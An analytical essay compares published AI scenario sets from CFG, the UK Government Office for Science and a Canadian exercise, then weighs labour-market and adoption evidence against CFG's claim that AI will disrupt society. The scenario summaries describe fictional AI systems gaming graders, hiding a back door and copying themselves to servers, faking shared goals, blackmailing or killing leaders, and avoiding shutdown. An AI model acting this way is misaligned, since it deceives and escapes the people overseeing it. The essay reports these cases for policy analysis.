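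Each story splits into two endings, and some invented companies recur across the stories. FrontierAI is the leading American developer, OmniAI is its open-weight rival, and EthosAI is the most cautious of the American leaders, while UnboundAI is a Chinese company.

### Gradual progress: Plateau and Big AI

The Plateau scenario combines gradual progress with widely distributed control of AI. CFG assumes that developers run out of good data and find synthetic data a costly and poor substitute. AI agents lose track of long tasks and learn to trick the software that grades them in training. Businesses need years to fit AI into complicated processes, and investors lose patience. Meanwhile, small, cheap models spread to phones and laptops.

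In early 2027 FrontierAI tries again, with a training run five times larger than any public model's. In the first ending, A Bright Winter, the new agent is only slightly better. AI shares crash and many start-ups fold, but open models keep prices low, and by 2029 most people regard AI as an ordinary tool. In another ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the training run works. Competitors hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later OmniAI publishes the weights of an equally good model, with safeguards designed to survive tampering. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027. Criminals and amateurs then use uncensored copies to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and small firms pay the closed developers for protection.

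Decentralised Mayhem hardly belongs in a scenario about a plateau, since it begins with a jump in capability. The damage depends partly on whether the training run succeeds, which no government decides, and partly on choices by OmniAI and European governments. OmniAI publishes its model despite knowing that it can find obscure software flaws, and European governments decline to restrict open models because their public services rely on them.

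In Big AI, progress is also fairly gradual, but a few American companies control it. Their agents transform whole sectors under human supervision. Compute matters more than anything else, and China is more than a year behind by early 2027 because it is short of chips. Users find it hard to switch because the agents come with the devices and services they already use. Five companies share control, so no single actor dominates, although in one ending they are rumoured to have quietly divided the market among themselves.

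The endings diverge in early 2027, when the US restricts open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In The Agent Economy, the rule effectively bans releasing these models. Europe responds by requiring any model developed with public money to be open, and a European company, NimbusAI, trains a competitive model on a new European cluster. Only one of the five American companies leaves the EU. In Silicon Blackmail, the US instead forbids cloud providers to host such training runs, claims that the ban applies abroad, and threatens to cut chip exports further. Two of the five companies suspend their European services, and the other three hint that they will follow unless the EU weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, and American companies begin pausing operations across the EU.

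Europe's position differs between the two endings mainly because in only one does it have a good model of its own when the Americans threaten to leave. Both endings also depend on a compute limit that might not work, since Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model that matched Grok 4, used only about one-seventeenth of the compute the limit allows.

### Fast progress: Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off

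The Diplomacy scenario begins with fast progress and a few leading American and Chinese companies. CFG assumes that AI helps improve itself, that alignment research falls behind, and that a public accident makes governments cooperate. The accident begins when a user keeps telling Nova, FrontierAI's new agent, to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a back door that it had hidden in FrontierAI's systems while helping engineers with security, and copies itself to rented servers. The copies make about $140,000, mostly by phishing, before FrontierAI and US Cyber Command shut them down.

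The sum is trivial, but the public is frightened. Governments pool money for safety research. In early 2029, EthosAI announces that it cannot make its newest model safe enough to release. The US and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both keep developing them internally.

From that point, the endings depend on whether safety research catches up. In Licensed Utopia, FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside a model, and researchers solve the problem of scheming AI six months later. A treaty then licenses a few companies, which accept inspections and pay a 25% tax that the member countries share. World economic growth reaches 7% a year. In Unstable Pause, developers switch to models that no longer reason in readable text, so the usual ways of inspecting them fail. The release ban makes this worse, because outside researchers cannot study the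 systems they are trying to make safe. In July 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive urges the US president to reconsider. Weeks later the government allows a year-long trial of AI researchers in classified data centres, and China does the same within days.

Both endings have the same ban on releases. The ban gives people more time, but it also leaves the best systems to a few companies and their governments. This is true even in the good ending, where many people worry about the power of the licensed firms.

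In the Arms Race scenario, AI progresses quickly under two centres of control, each backed by a state. Each government believes that AI will decide who is militarily superior, and neither can verify what the other is doing. In 2026 the US president brings the three leading American developers into a secret project that only 200 people know about. China merges its own AI companies into a consortium. In 2027 China steals the weights of several American models with an insider's help and catches up by June, but it has trouble running the models on its own chips and later falls behind. In July 2028, fearing that the US will soon have superhuman AI, China proposes a mutual pause on military AI and links the pause to its own conduct towards Taiwan. The US refuses because it could not verify compliance.

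A month later, China lands troops on Taiwan in Hot War and blockades the island in Multipolar World. In Hot War, both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliation follows within seconds. After strikes on American data centres, the US threatens to treat any more such strikes as a nuclear first strike. In Multipolar World, the two sides agree after a nuclear standoff to pause some military programmes, with outside auditors at data centres and chip factories. The EU, which helps to run the monitoring, argues that it cannot monitor what it does not understand and gets permission to build advanced AI itself, which results in three blocs.

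Take-off is the fastest of the five scenarios. CFG assumes that AI takes over its own development, that enormous investments pay off, and that governments back their national champions while safety work is delayed. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because experiments need scarce chips. A year later, research at FrontierAI and UnboundAI runs at three times its old pace.

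Control of AI then spreads. FrontierAI publishes an open-weight agent in late 2027, and UnboundAI releases its own models two days later. In November 2028 FrontierAI makes Pantheon, a system that could do nearly every remote office job, available to the public. Two months later UnboundAI releases Sage, a family of superintelligent agents, and publishes the weights of two of its three versions. Terrorists use an uncensored copy to engineer a virus and release it at an airport. Intelligence agencies, which also have superintelligent AI, notice in time to ground the flights, and only a few people die. By 2030 AI runs whole organisations while people approve its recommendations.

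The two endings differ in whether the AI systems share human goals, not in any single event, and hardly anyone in the story can tell which is true until early 2032. In The Cognitive Revolution, the systems mostly share those goals. The economy grows by more than 10% a year, most countries pay a basic income, and humanity eventually slows progress down to decide what kind of future it wants. In Loss of Control, the systems have only been pretending to share them. They have leaders killed or blackmailed, then build a successor that pursues a compromise among their different goals. The successor keeps humans in comfortable enclaves, where the human population falls to 220 million by 2196.

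The Take-off story is faster than CFG's own projection for that scenario. In the story, training compute grows more than fivefold a year, and the flagship models of summer 2028 took over 10^29 FLOP to train. The projection reaches about 4 × 10^28 FLOP that year. The story counts many rounds of later training, which may explain part of the gap.

### The British scenarios

The table gives the scores out of 5 that the Government Office for Science published for capability and distribution. A high distribution score means that control is widely shared and access is easy.

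| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | After a market correction in 2028, developers concentrate on products. Public opposition and legal risk limit the use of AI, and it adds little to growth. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheap open models, and attackers generally outpace defenders. |
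| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Dangerous accidents have led allies to agree on safety standards. People supervise most AI work, and wages rise. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Firms replace office staff in large numbers. Only half of those displaced find new work. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | The leading system hides goals of its own and controls critical systems. The economy booms, with unemployment above recession levels. |

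The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have almost the same AI but very different security. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws about as fast as attackers find them. In Open Frontier, criminals and states run weeks-long hacking campaigns, and some AI systems escape their operators, gather resources and avoid shutdown. So the office expects serious harm from modest AI if enough people have it.

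Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of AI capability. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and British wages grow as they did in the early 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms use it to employ fewer people, and the drop in spending by the unemployed cancels nearly all of the growth AI would have brought. The difference cannot be attributed to concentration alone, because the scenarios also differ in global cooperation, which scores 5 in Augmented Growth and 1 in Transformation Economy.

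The British Take-Off scenario resembles CFG's Loss of Control until the AI acts. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. The office leaves the outcome open, saying only that the system could go to extreme lengths to keep or gain power during the 2030s.

### A Canadian exercise and two hopeful pathways

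In March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) combines five speeds of progress, two degrees of controllability and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or so, or one). This gives 30 possible futures, and the paper describes five of them for 2030.

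- **AI Stall.** AI is hardly more capable than in 2026, but it is more reliable, and many companies in many countries have it. Misuse grows as it spreads.
- **Precarious Precipice.** AI does expert work that takes people hours or days, and one breakthrough could lead to superintelligence. Countries that adopt it slowly fall behind, while those that adopt it too thoroughly may lose the ability to decide for themselves.
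- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more superintelligences exist, and their owners control them. The main danger is war.
- **Hyperpower.** One company or government controls the only superintelligence and uses it to hold back rivals. The main danger is permanent tyranny.
- **Rogue ASI.** One or more superintelligences (artificial superintelligence, or ASI) escape human control altogether.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favour extreme cases when choosing scenarios. They think it highly unlikely that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence by 2030, but they include two scenarios in which someone does, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

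Controllability is a useful third variable because spreading AI among many developers doesn't protect people if the developers can't control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use one scenario, Rogue ASI, to cover both a single system and several, since they expect humans to lose either way. CFG's Loss of Control scenario supports this. Its AI systems come from different developers and have different goals, but they strike a bargain that excludes people.

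The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, thinks the debate about AI dwells on AGI, short timelines and centralised control. To broaden it, the institute developed two more hopeful futures, each with a timeline and trade-offs. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems with limited agency, which assist people instead of acting on their own, and society gets many of the benefits it expects from AGI. In the d/acc pathway (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), communities and open projects build technology with an emphasis on defence and resilience. One trade-off is that rich communities can afford backup systems that poor ones cannot.

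Most of the experts interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. Their preference is weak evidence that it could last, since companies would have to keep giving up the profits from autonomous agents. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that only one of 39 people in his online survey had voted to ban such agents, although his question implied a permanent ban. Neither Tool AI nor d/acc has an obvious place on the axes of speed and control. Tool AI limits what the systems may do by themselves, whoever owns them. In d/acc, control is widely shared, but the acceleration is in science, governance and infrastructure, with no take-off in AI itself.

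### What a six-month lead is worth

Speed and control appear to be related in the scores from the UK Government Office for Science. The average distribution score is 4 in the two slow scenarios and 2 in the three faster ones. The office chose the scores, so they are not evidence about the world, but they reflect its argument that being six months behind matters less when progress is slow.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a lead of L years means having g^L times as much effective compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, so g is 12. A six-month lead then means having 12^0.5, or about 3.5, times as much. If all progress were three times as fast, effective compute would grow by a factor of 12³, or 1,728, each year, and the same lead would mean having 12^1.5, or about 42, times as much.

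If the leader and a company now six months behind it both worked three times as fast, the follower would reach the leader's present level in two months instead of six, and the gap would still be 3.5-fold. The gap would grow to 42-fold only if the follower stayed six months behind or the leader sped up alone.

| What happens to a six-month lead | Leader's advantage | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
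|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 3.5-fold | 6 months |
| Both speed up threefold | 3.5-fold | 2 months |
| Both speed up threefold, but the follower stays six months behind | 42-fold | 6 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, after six months | 42-fold | 18 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, after a year | about 500-fold | 30 months |

A follower could stay six months behind if the delay came from something that AI does not speed up, such as building a power station or waiting for permission. In the British Take-Off, the US government and its companies choose to release the best systems to the public about six months late. If the pace of progress had tripled, that delay would leave everyone outside their partnership 42-fold behind. Similarly, in CFG's Take-off, the open model that FrontierAI advertises as AGI in late 2027 is already five months out of date, a 22-fold difference at the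 tripled pace.

The last two rows show that fast progress could concentrate control. A developer speeds up once its AI is good enough to do research, and its lead grows while everyone else continues as before. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the first project to automate AI research might make decades of progress in a few months if it also has plenty of compute. In CFG's Take-off, FrontierAI and UnboundAI both pull away from their domestic competitors in this way.

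These factors describe inputs, and nobody knows how much more a developer could do with the extra inputs. If the exponent in the scaling law is 0.05, a 3.5-fold advantage lowers a model's loss by 6% and a 42-fold advantage lowers it by 17%. That might be the difference between an assistant and a scientist, or it might be barely noticeable. A leader would also need a great many chips to speed up threefold for a whole year.

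Experience so far does not fit the argument well, since the gap between open and closed models has narrowed during a period of rapid progress, as the British office concedes. This is still consistent with the table, in which followers keep up as long as they get the same tools at about the same time. Until recently they could, because the leaders sold their best models to anyone who paid. If companies keep their best research systems to themselves, followers would lose that access and could fall behind.

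Control of AI can also speed up or slow down scaling. In Silicon Blackmail, the dominant companies care more about keeping users than about better models, so CFG projects slower growth in compute than in The Agent Economy. In Arms Race, concentration speeds up development because the American project combines the methods of three companies. According to the British office, the high costs of a chip shortage favour the richest developers, but a shortage severe enough to stop the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up.

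### What could stop a leader from pulling away

Theft is the fastest way to close a gap. In Arms Race, China catches up within months of stealing the American models. A stolen model gives the thief the leader's current level but not necessarily its pace of progress. If the leader still progressed three times as fast, it would regain a 3.5-fold advantage in three months. But if the stolen model could itself do research, the thief would speed up too, as far as its chips allowed. This suggests that theft becomes more valuable as AI research becomes more automated, and that leaders will spend more to prevent it.

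Ideas spread between developers more easily than model weights do. In the Decentralised Mayhem scenario, OmniAI takes only four months to match FrontierAI, after rival firms have hired people who know how the breakthrough worked. In Big AI, developers offer top researchers tens of millions of dollars, and researchers who move take their methods with them. Distillation also helps rivals catch up, but a developer that uses its best system only for its own research gives them no outputs to copy. It also needs fewer researchers, so fewer might leave.

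Governments can use competition law to keep several developers in business, or they can leave only one through nationalisation or a forced merger. In CFG's Take-off scenario, the US president worries about the power growing inside FrontierAI and asks the company to release its AI, Pantheon, in return for government contracts and fewer legal obstacles. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. This is a strange safeguard, since it depends on the AI's support.

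Rivals might also sabotage the leader. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for a kind of deterrence in which states would disable any project that seemed about to win sole dominance. But the leader is likely to be the most capable of sabotage. In Arms Race, an American cyberattack delays China's project by a month, and in Hyperpower, the owner of the first superintelligence uses it to prevent anyone else from ever building one.

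An agreement could cap capabilities, so that the leader has to wait while others catch up. In Licensed Utopia, the treaty countries review the cap every year and raise it by a large-majority vote. The cap stops any company from getting far ahead, but licences are hard to get and only a few companies have them. Having a few approved companies may well be safer than having a single winner, but it still doesn't spread control of AI widely.

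### Fast progress with wide control

The table sorts the scenarios from the three sets by speed and control. The placements are rough, and the table omits Rogue ASI because that scenario could have any number of developers.

| Combination | European set | British set | Canadian set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or gradual, wide control | Plateau | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | AI Stall |
| Slow or gradual, narrow control | Big AI | none | none |
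| Middle speed | none | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Precarious Precipice |
| Fast, narrow control | Diplomacy, Arms Race | Take-Off | Hypercompetition, Hyperpower |
| Fast, wide control | Take-off | none | none |

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) probably has a scenario in the last row because of the models that DeepSeek released in January 2025. CFG saw these models, and others from Alibaba, as signs that the American lead might shrink and that automated AI research could develop in many places at once. In response, it added a more distributed Take-off ending, but it does not say which of the two endings it added. The two endings share a story until 2030, in which open Chinese models keep pace and second-tier companies release their own superintelligent models.

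Control spreads in that story because two rivals choose to spread it. FrontierAI publishes an open model partly to keep China from becoming the world's default supplier. UnboundAI publishes Sage, after weeks of argument, because it fears American dominance. Under the same rivalry in The British Take-Off, leading developers instead stop publishing their weights to protect them from theft and misuse. Both reactions are believable, so speed alone does not determine how widely people share control. A planner with only one of the two stories will miss this.

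The nearest Canadian scenario is a version of Hypercompetition in which two American companies, two Chinese companies and one from elsewhere have superintelligence. This might count as wide control if the axis measures the number of developers, but the chief executive and a few colleagues give the orders inside each company, and governments may be working for them. The companies attack each other's computers and might go on to use the armies of the governments they control. People outside these five small groups benefit little from the division of power among them.

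Planners have reason to look more closely at this combination. In late 2026 progress is fast, several American companies are close together, and open-weight models are only months behind. If these conditions continued while AI research sped up, the world would be closer to CFG's Take-off scenario than to the British one. Much would then depend on whether defenders had better AI than attackers. They do in CFG's scenario, where intelligence agencies use superintelligent systems to detect the virus plot, but many poorer regions cannot afford AI-powered cyber defence.

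None of the scenario sets includes a take-off in which many parties control AI and people remain in charge of it. The Cognitive Revolution comes closest. Its people are rich and safe, and AI consults them regularly, but by 2031 they can no longer follow how their economy works.

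## Why a non-disruptive future is regarded as unlikely

The Centre for Future Generations concludes from its scenarios that AI will probably disrupt society even if it hardly improves any further. A government that accepts this conclusion cannot treat slow progress as a reason to wait.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has made three claims of increasing strength about a non-disruptive AI future. A heading in its key takeaways reads "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", and the text below adds that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". The strongest claim is the headline of its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The difference matters to planners because a future with a 10% chance still deserves a plan, unlike an impossible one. CFG gives no argument for impossibility, so the claim worth testing is the weakest one, that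 such scenarios are unlikely.

CFG also slips from "can" to "will". In the takeaways it writes that widespread use of current AI can change the nature of work. In a longer analysis, the Centre for Future Generations writes that such changes will happen whether or not there are further breakthroughs. Getting from one to the other takes four premises, which CFG does not number but which are fairly easy to find in its text:

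1. Existing AI systems can already change a great deal of work and many institutions.
2. People and firms will adopt these systems widely even if capabilities stall.
3. Laws, schools and other institutions adapt more slowly than AI spreads.
4. Where people resist the change, their resistance is disruptive too.

### Why the scenarios themselves are no evidence

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose its scenarios for their relevance to policy, not their probability, and dropped some futures that it did not consider unlikely. A set chosen this way would probably leave out a non-disruptive future whether the chance of one was 5% or 60%. In its press release, CFG nevertheless presents the coming transformation as something the scenarios demonstrate, because it happens in all of them.

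Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly. How far an observation should move someone from one hypothesis towards another depends on the ratio

P(observation | calm is unlikely) / P(observation | calm is likely).

The set contains no calm scenario. CFG was looking for futures that would worry a policymaker, so it would almost certainly have left out a calm scenario whether or not a calm future was likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the omission is almost no evidence about the odds of a calm future.

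CFG's nine core factors leave out job losses, mass uptake and public backlash, which would show most directly whether AI was disrupting society. Of the 210 combinations that remained after CFG's exclusions, seven still describe a quiet future, with adequate guardrails and no economically useful agents, automated AI research, powerful open-weight models or arms race. They differ only in who leads and whether there is a treaty. CFG does not say what happened to these seven.

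A Bright Winter, the milder ending of Plateau, is the closest CFG's published scenarios come to a calm future. Most people have time to adapt, and writers and artists work with AI tools instead of losing their jobs to them. Cybercrime rises, but large firms and essential services can defend themselves. The worst upheaval is a crash in AI shares, from which investors start to recover within about a year. If this future counts as non-disruptive, it contradicts CFG's own claim that "there is no business-as-usual scenario".

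The claim therefore has to rest on its premises, and on what "disruptive" means.

### Scale, speed and domain

A change can be disruptive because it affects many people, comes quickly, or reaches a part of life that people thought was settled. CFG doesn't say how much of any of these it has in mind.

Job loss, one of the factors the paper set aside, does have a threshold for scale. The paper defines job loss as US unemployment at least 5 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is about 8.5 million more people out of work, an increase comparable to that of a severe recession.

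In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes an absorption test for speed. AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt to it within years, but probably doesn't if it overwhelms them within months. Makrehchi argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier revolution, although the printing press took decades. By this test, a technology can change nearly everything without counting as a break with the past if it does so slowly enough.

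When there are several domains, disruption in at least one can be likely even if it is unlikely in each. CFG names four: work, culture, education and the distribution of power. If each independently had a 40% chance of serious disruption by some date, the chance of at least one disruption would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. These numbers are invented, and the real domains influence one another, which would lower the chance of at least one. Still, CFG could be right that a future with no disruption anywhere is unlikely, even if a minister is right to doubt that jobs will disappear.

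### How widely people use AI

The best summary of the American evidence is *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The review's estimates of AI adoption differ by a factor of four.

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Firms that use AI | about 20% |
| Household survey | Employed people who use AI at work | over 40% |
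| Ramp, an expense-management company | Its own clients that pay for AI | over 50% |
| Survey of executives | Employees who use AI at work | over 80% |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. Imagine 100 firms, of which 20 have 40 employees each and use AI, and 80 have five employees each and don't. The 20% of firms that use AI then employ 67% of the workers (800 of 1,200). SIEPR notes that the surveys agree much more closely when each is weighted by employment. Ramp's clients also include an unusually high share of technology companies. The European figures that CFG used in 2025 have a similar problem. Eurostat found that 8% of EU enterprises used AI in 2023, while a private survey found 33% for the same year.

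All the American surveys show rapid growth in AI use, and use by individuals has grown faster still. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. CFG's threshold for quick uptake was a billion weekly users across all AI products, so ChatGPT alone had reached about 80% of it.

However, most firms use AI for very little. SIEPR finds that even adopters usually limit it to one or two business functions, or use it occasionally in more, and that most are still running pilots. So Premise 2 is well supported if "adopt" means that people have and use the tools, but much less so if it means that firms have reorganised around them. CFG partly concedes this in its Plateau scenario, where the transformation arrives incrementally.

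All of this adoption also happened while AI was improving quickly, so nobody has seen what firms do when the improvement stops. Some would lose interest, as investors do in A Bright Winter. Others might invest more, because it is easier to rebuild a department around a tool that will still be current in three years.

### Jobs

CFG's 2025 evidence on employment was thin. CFG counted 5,400 US technology jobs cut because of AI since 2023, but American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. It reported that a quarter of chief executives planned to cut staff by at least 5% because of generative AI, which is evidence only of their intentions. It also mentioned that Duolingo, a language-learning company, made teams prove that AI could not do a job before they hired a person, but one company's policy does not establish a labour-market trend. Its most substantial evidence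 was a finding that organisations using AI post 12% fewer vacancies for non-AI jobs. SIEPR, drawing on more recent research, sees no evidence that adopting AI reduces a firm's job postings.

The 2026 data for the whole workforce are reassuring. SIEPR divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, which looks like a generally weak labour market. Only 5% of firms in the Census survey report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. Firms that bought AI for their staff grew by 10% in the following two years, although this may be because growing firms can afford it.

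Young people have done worse. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some of them, especially in computer science, face conditions as hard as in a major recession. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career software developers and customer service staff had fallen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while older colleagues in the same occupations kept their jobs.

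The timing counts against AI as the cause, because the models of 2022 could do little of this work. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and two later papers find that hiring in exposed occupations fell after that but before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added controls for such factors, the decline became notable only from 2024, when AI was a more believable cause.

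The largest recent estimate of missing white-collar jobs comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers stress that employers are mostly not hiring people rather than dismissing them.

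The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimates twice as many by projecting forward the 1.9% annual growth from 2015 to 2019 in a similar group of industries. The longer baseline includes the 2008–09 recession, which probably explains part of the difference. Changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point, compounded over seven years, changes a benchmark of this size by about 1.2 million jobs, or most of the gap in the November report.

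It is harder to establish what caused the shortfall than to measure it. Irwin and Brown report the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in the report's subtitle, which describes AI as "narrowing the first rung of office careers". The most direct evidence on AI's role concerns entry-level vacancies. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of all postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. If the average share were 20%, this would be a real but modest drop to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

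These findings conflict less than they seem to. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job does not raise any occupation's unemployment rate. AI could therefore keep graduates out of a profession for years before the effect appeared in SIEPR's comparison. Even so, nothing in the data comes near CFG's threshold of 5 points.

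Jobs can also be disrupted without any net loss. *Workforce in motion*, a September report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the US economy may create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The projection includes causes other than AI, but it shows why a stable unemployment rate would not rule out disruption.

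### From faster tasks to a larger economy

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can speed up particular tasks. SIEPR reports that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% in a large call centre, and by 30% among the newest and least skilled staff, with no improvement for the most skilled. Programmers finished a set task 56% faster with one coding tool, though another study found gains of 10% to 30% at different firms. AI can also make results worse. When researchers gave an AI adviser to Kenyan entrepreneurs, the weaker ones followed its generic advice and earned lower profits than those who had no adviser.

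CFG's example for this premise was that AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis. That is evidence of what AI can do in tests, which differ from hospitals. In medical practice, SIEPR finds that using AI to write up doctors' notes saves only a little time, and doctors have to check the notes for mistakes.

Large savings on a few tasks add up to little for the economy as a whole. The usual estimate is roughly

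gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average saving on those tasks.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 14.4% of their cost. Multiplying these figures gives a total gain of 0.66% over the decade. He took both figures from early experiments, and better AI would raise them. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% of their cost, the gain would be 6%. Neither calculation includes new products or scientific discoveries, which might matter more than savings on existing work. By contrast, CFG cited a consultancy's estimate that AI could add up to €15 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

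So far, AI's aggregate effect on the economy is hard to find. Four in five executives told the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that their AI investments had changed neither headcount nor productivity. Some delay is normal. Firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the gains appeared in the statistics only in the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganised. New technology can even lower measured productivity at first, while employees spend time on the reorganisation.

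A decade in which AI adds little to the economy could still be disruptive for some people. If a bank replaces its junior analysts with software and the analysts take worse-paid jobs elsewhere, total output may barely move. Macroeconomic estimates are therefore poor evidence against disruption, even though they are good evidence against an economic boom.

### Slow institutions

CFG's main example of slow institutions is the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass, with ChatGPT appearing partway through. By 2025 the European Commission had already begun simplifying the law.

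Slow institutions do not necessarily make AI disruptive, because firms are institutions too. The same habits, procedures and legal worries that keep a ministry from adapting to AI keep an insurance company from using it. If every organisation is slow, AI's effects will be slow, and the law may have time to catch up. The argument for disruption is strongest where individuals can use AI without waiting for their organisation. A student can use a chatbot on the day it comes out, while a university may need a year to change its examinations and much longer to decide what a degree should certify.

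Education therefore supports CFG's argument better than employment does, but CFG only asserts that schools must rethink their purpose and gives no measure of how they have changed. The evidence about science is firmer. According to SIEPR, researchers who adopt AI tools publish more papers, but AI adoption narrows the range of topics that scientists study and reduces their engagement with one another's work. Productivity figures would not show the narrower range of topics or the reduced engagement.

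Institutions can also move quickly under pressure. CFG rightly cites the Hollywood strikes of 2023 as a sign of upheaval, but the writers' strike ended after about five months with a contract that limited how studios may use AI. Under Makrehchi's test, this outcome would count as successful absorption.

### Resistance

Some of CFG's other examples of a backlash are weaker. More than 8,000 communities on the discussion site Reddit closed temporarily in 2023, but their users were mainly protesting against charges that would put independent apps out of business. CFG links the charges to the sale of training data, which was not the users' main complaint. The polling CFG reports is also mixed. Only 39% of Europeans expect AI to do more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China, but optimism in France, Germany and Britain had risen by 8 to 10 percentage points in a year.

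Alarm about AI has been visible since then. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety fears took over public debate in September 2026, after a security incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. Sinha counts at least one such episode a year since 2023, which suggests that the alarm tends to fade. In education, some critics reject the tools altogether. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk in a California university series on AI in education, objects even to calling AI normal.

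In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more theoretical case for taking resistance seriously, criticising scenarios in which society slides gradually towards catastrophe and nobody fights back. People respond to what they expect, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because they think it will fail. Jedlička calls a social rupture caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". It could happen before such AI exists, or even if such AI is never built. American export controls on AI chips, another of CFG's examples, fit this idea quite well, because they have rearranged supply chains mostly on the basis of what governments think AI will become.

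But resistance also counts against premise 2, because work and education change less if unions, parents and voters keep AI out of offices and schools. CFG counts both adoption and opposition to it as disruption, which makes its claim very hard to refute. Only a slow spread of AI that few people fight over could refute it, and some scholars think that is happening.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate species that might become superintelligent.

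*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument about timing on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains the three stages with an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, and using it to build a legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion is the widespread use of that tool by law firms, which requires changes in training, procedure and liability that no laboratory can speed up. Most AI news is about invention, but most of the effects on society come from diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

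Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) do not predict a future without disruption, though people often read them that way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They point out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They expect further surprises even from the spread of existing capabilities, a view close to CFG's first premise.

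Their 2026 statements go further in this direction. Narayanan (2026) maintains in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as self-improving AI, and expects future jobs to be "radically different". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", but that people and organisations will determine the speed of that change. They agree with CFG that the change will be large but disagree about how fast it will come.

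The historian Lee Vinsel takes a genuinely calm view. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, and even finds this boring.

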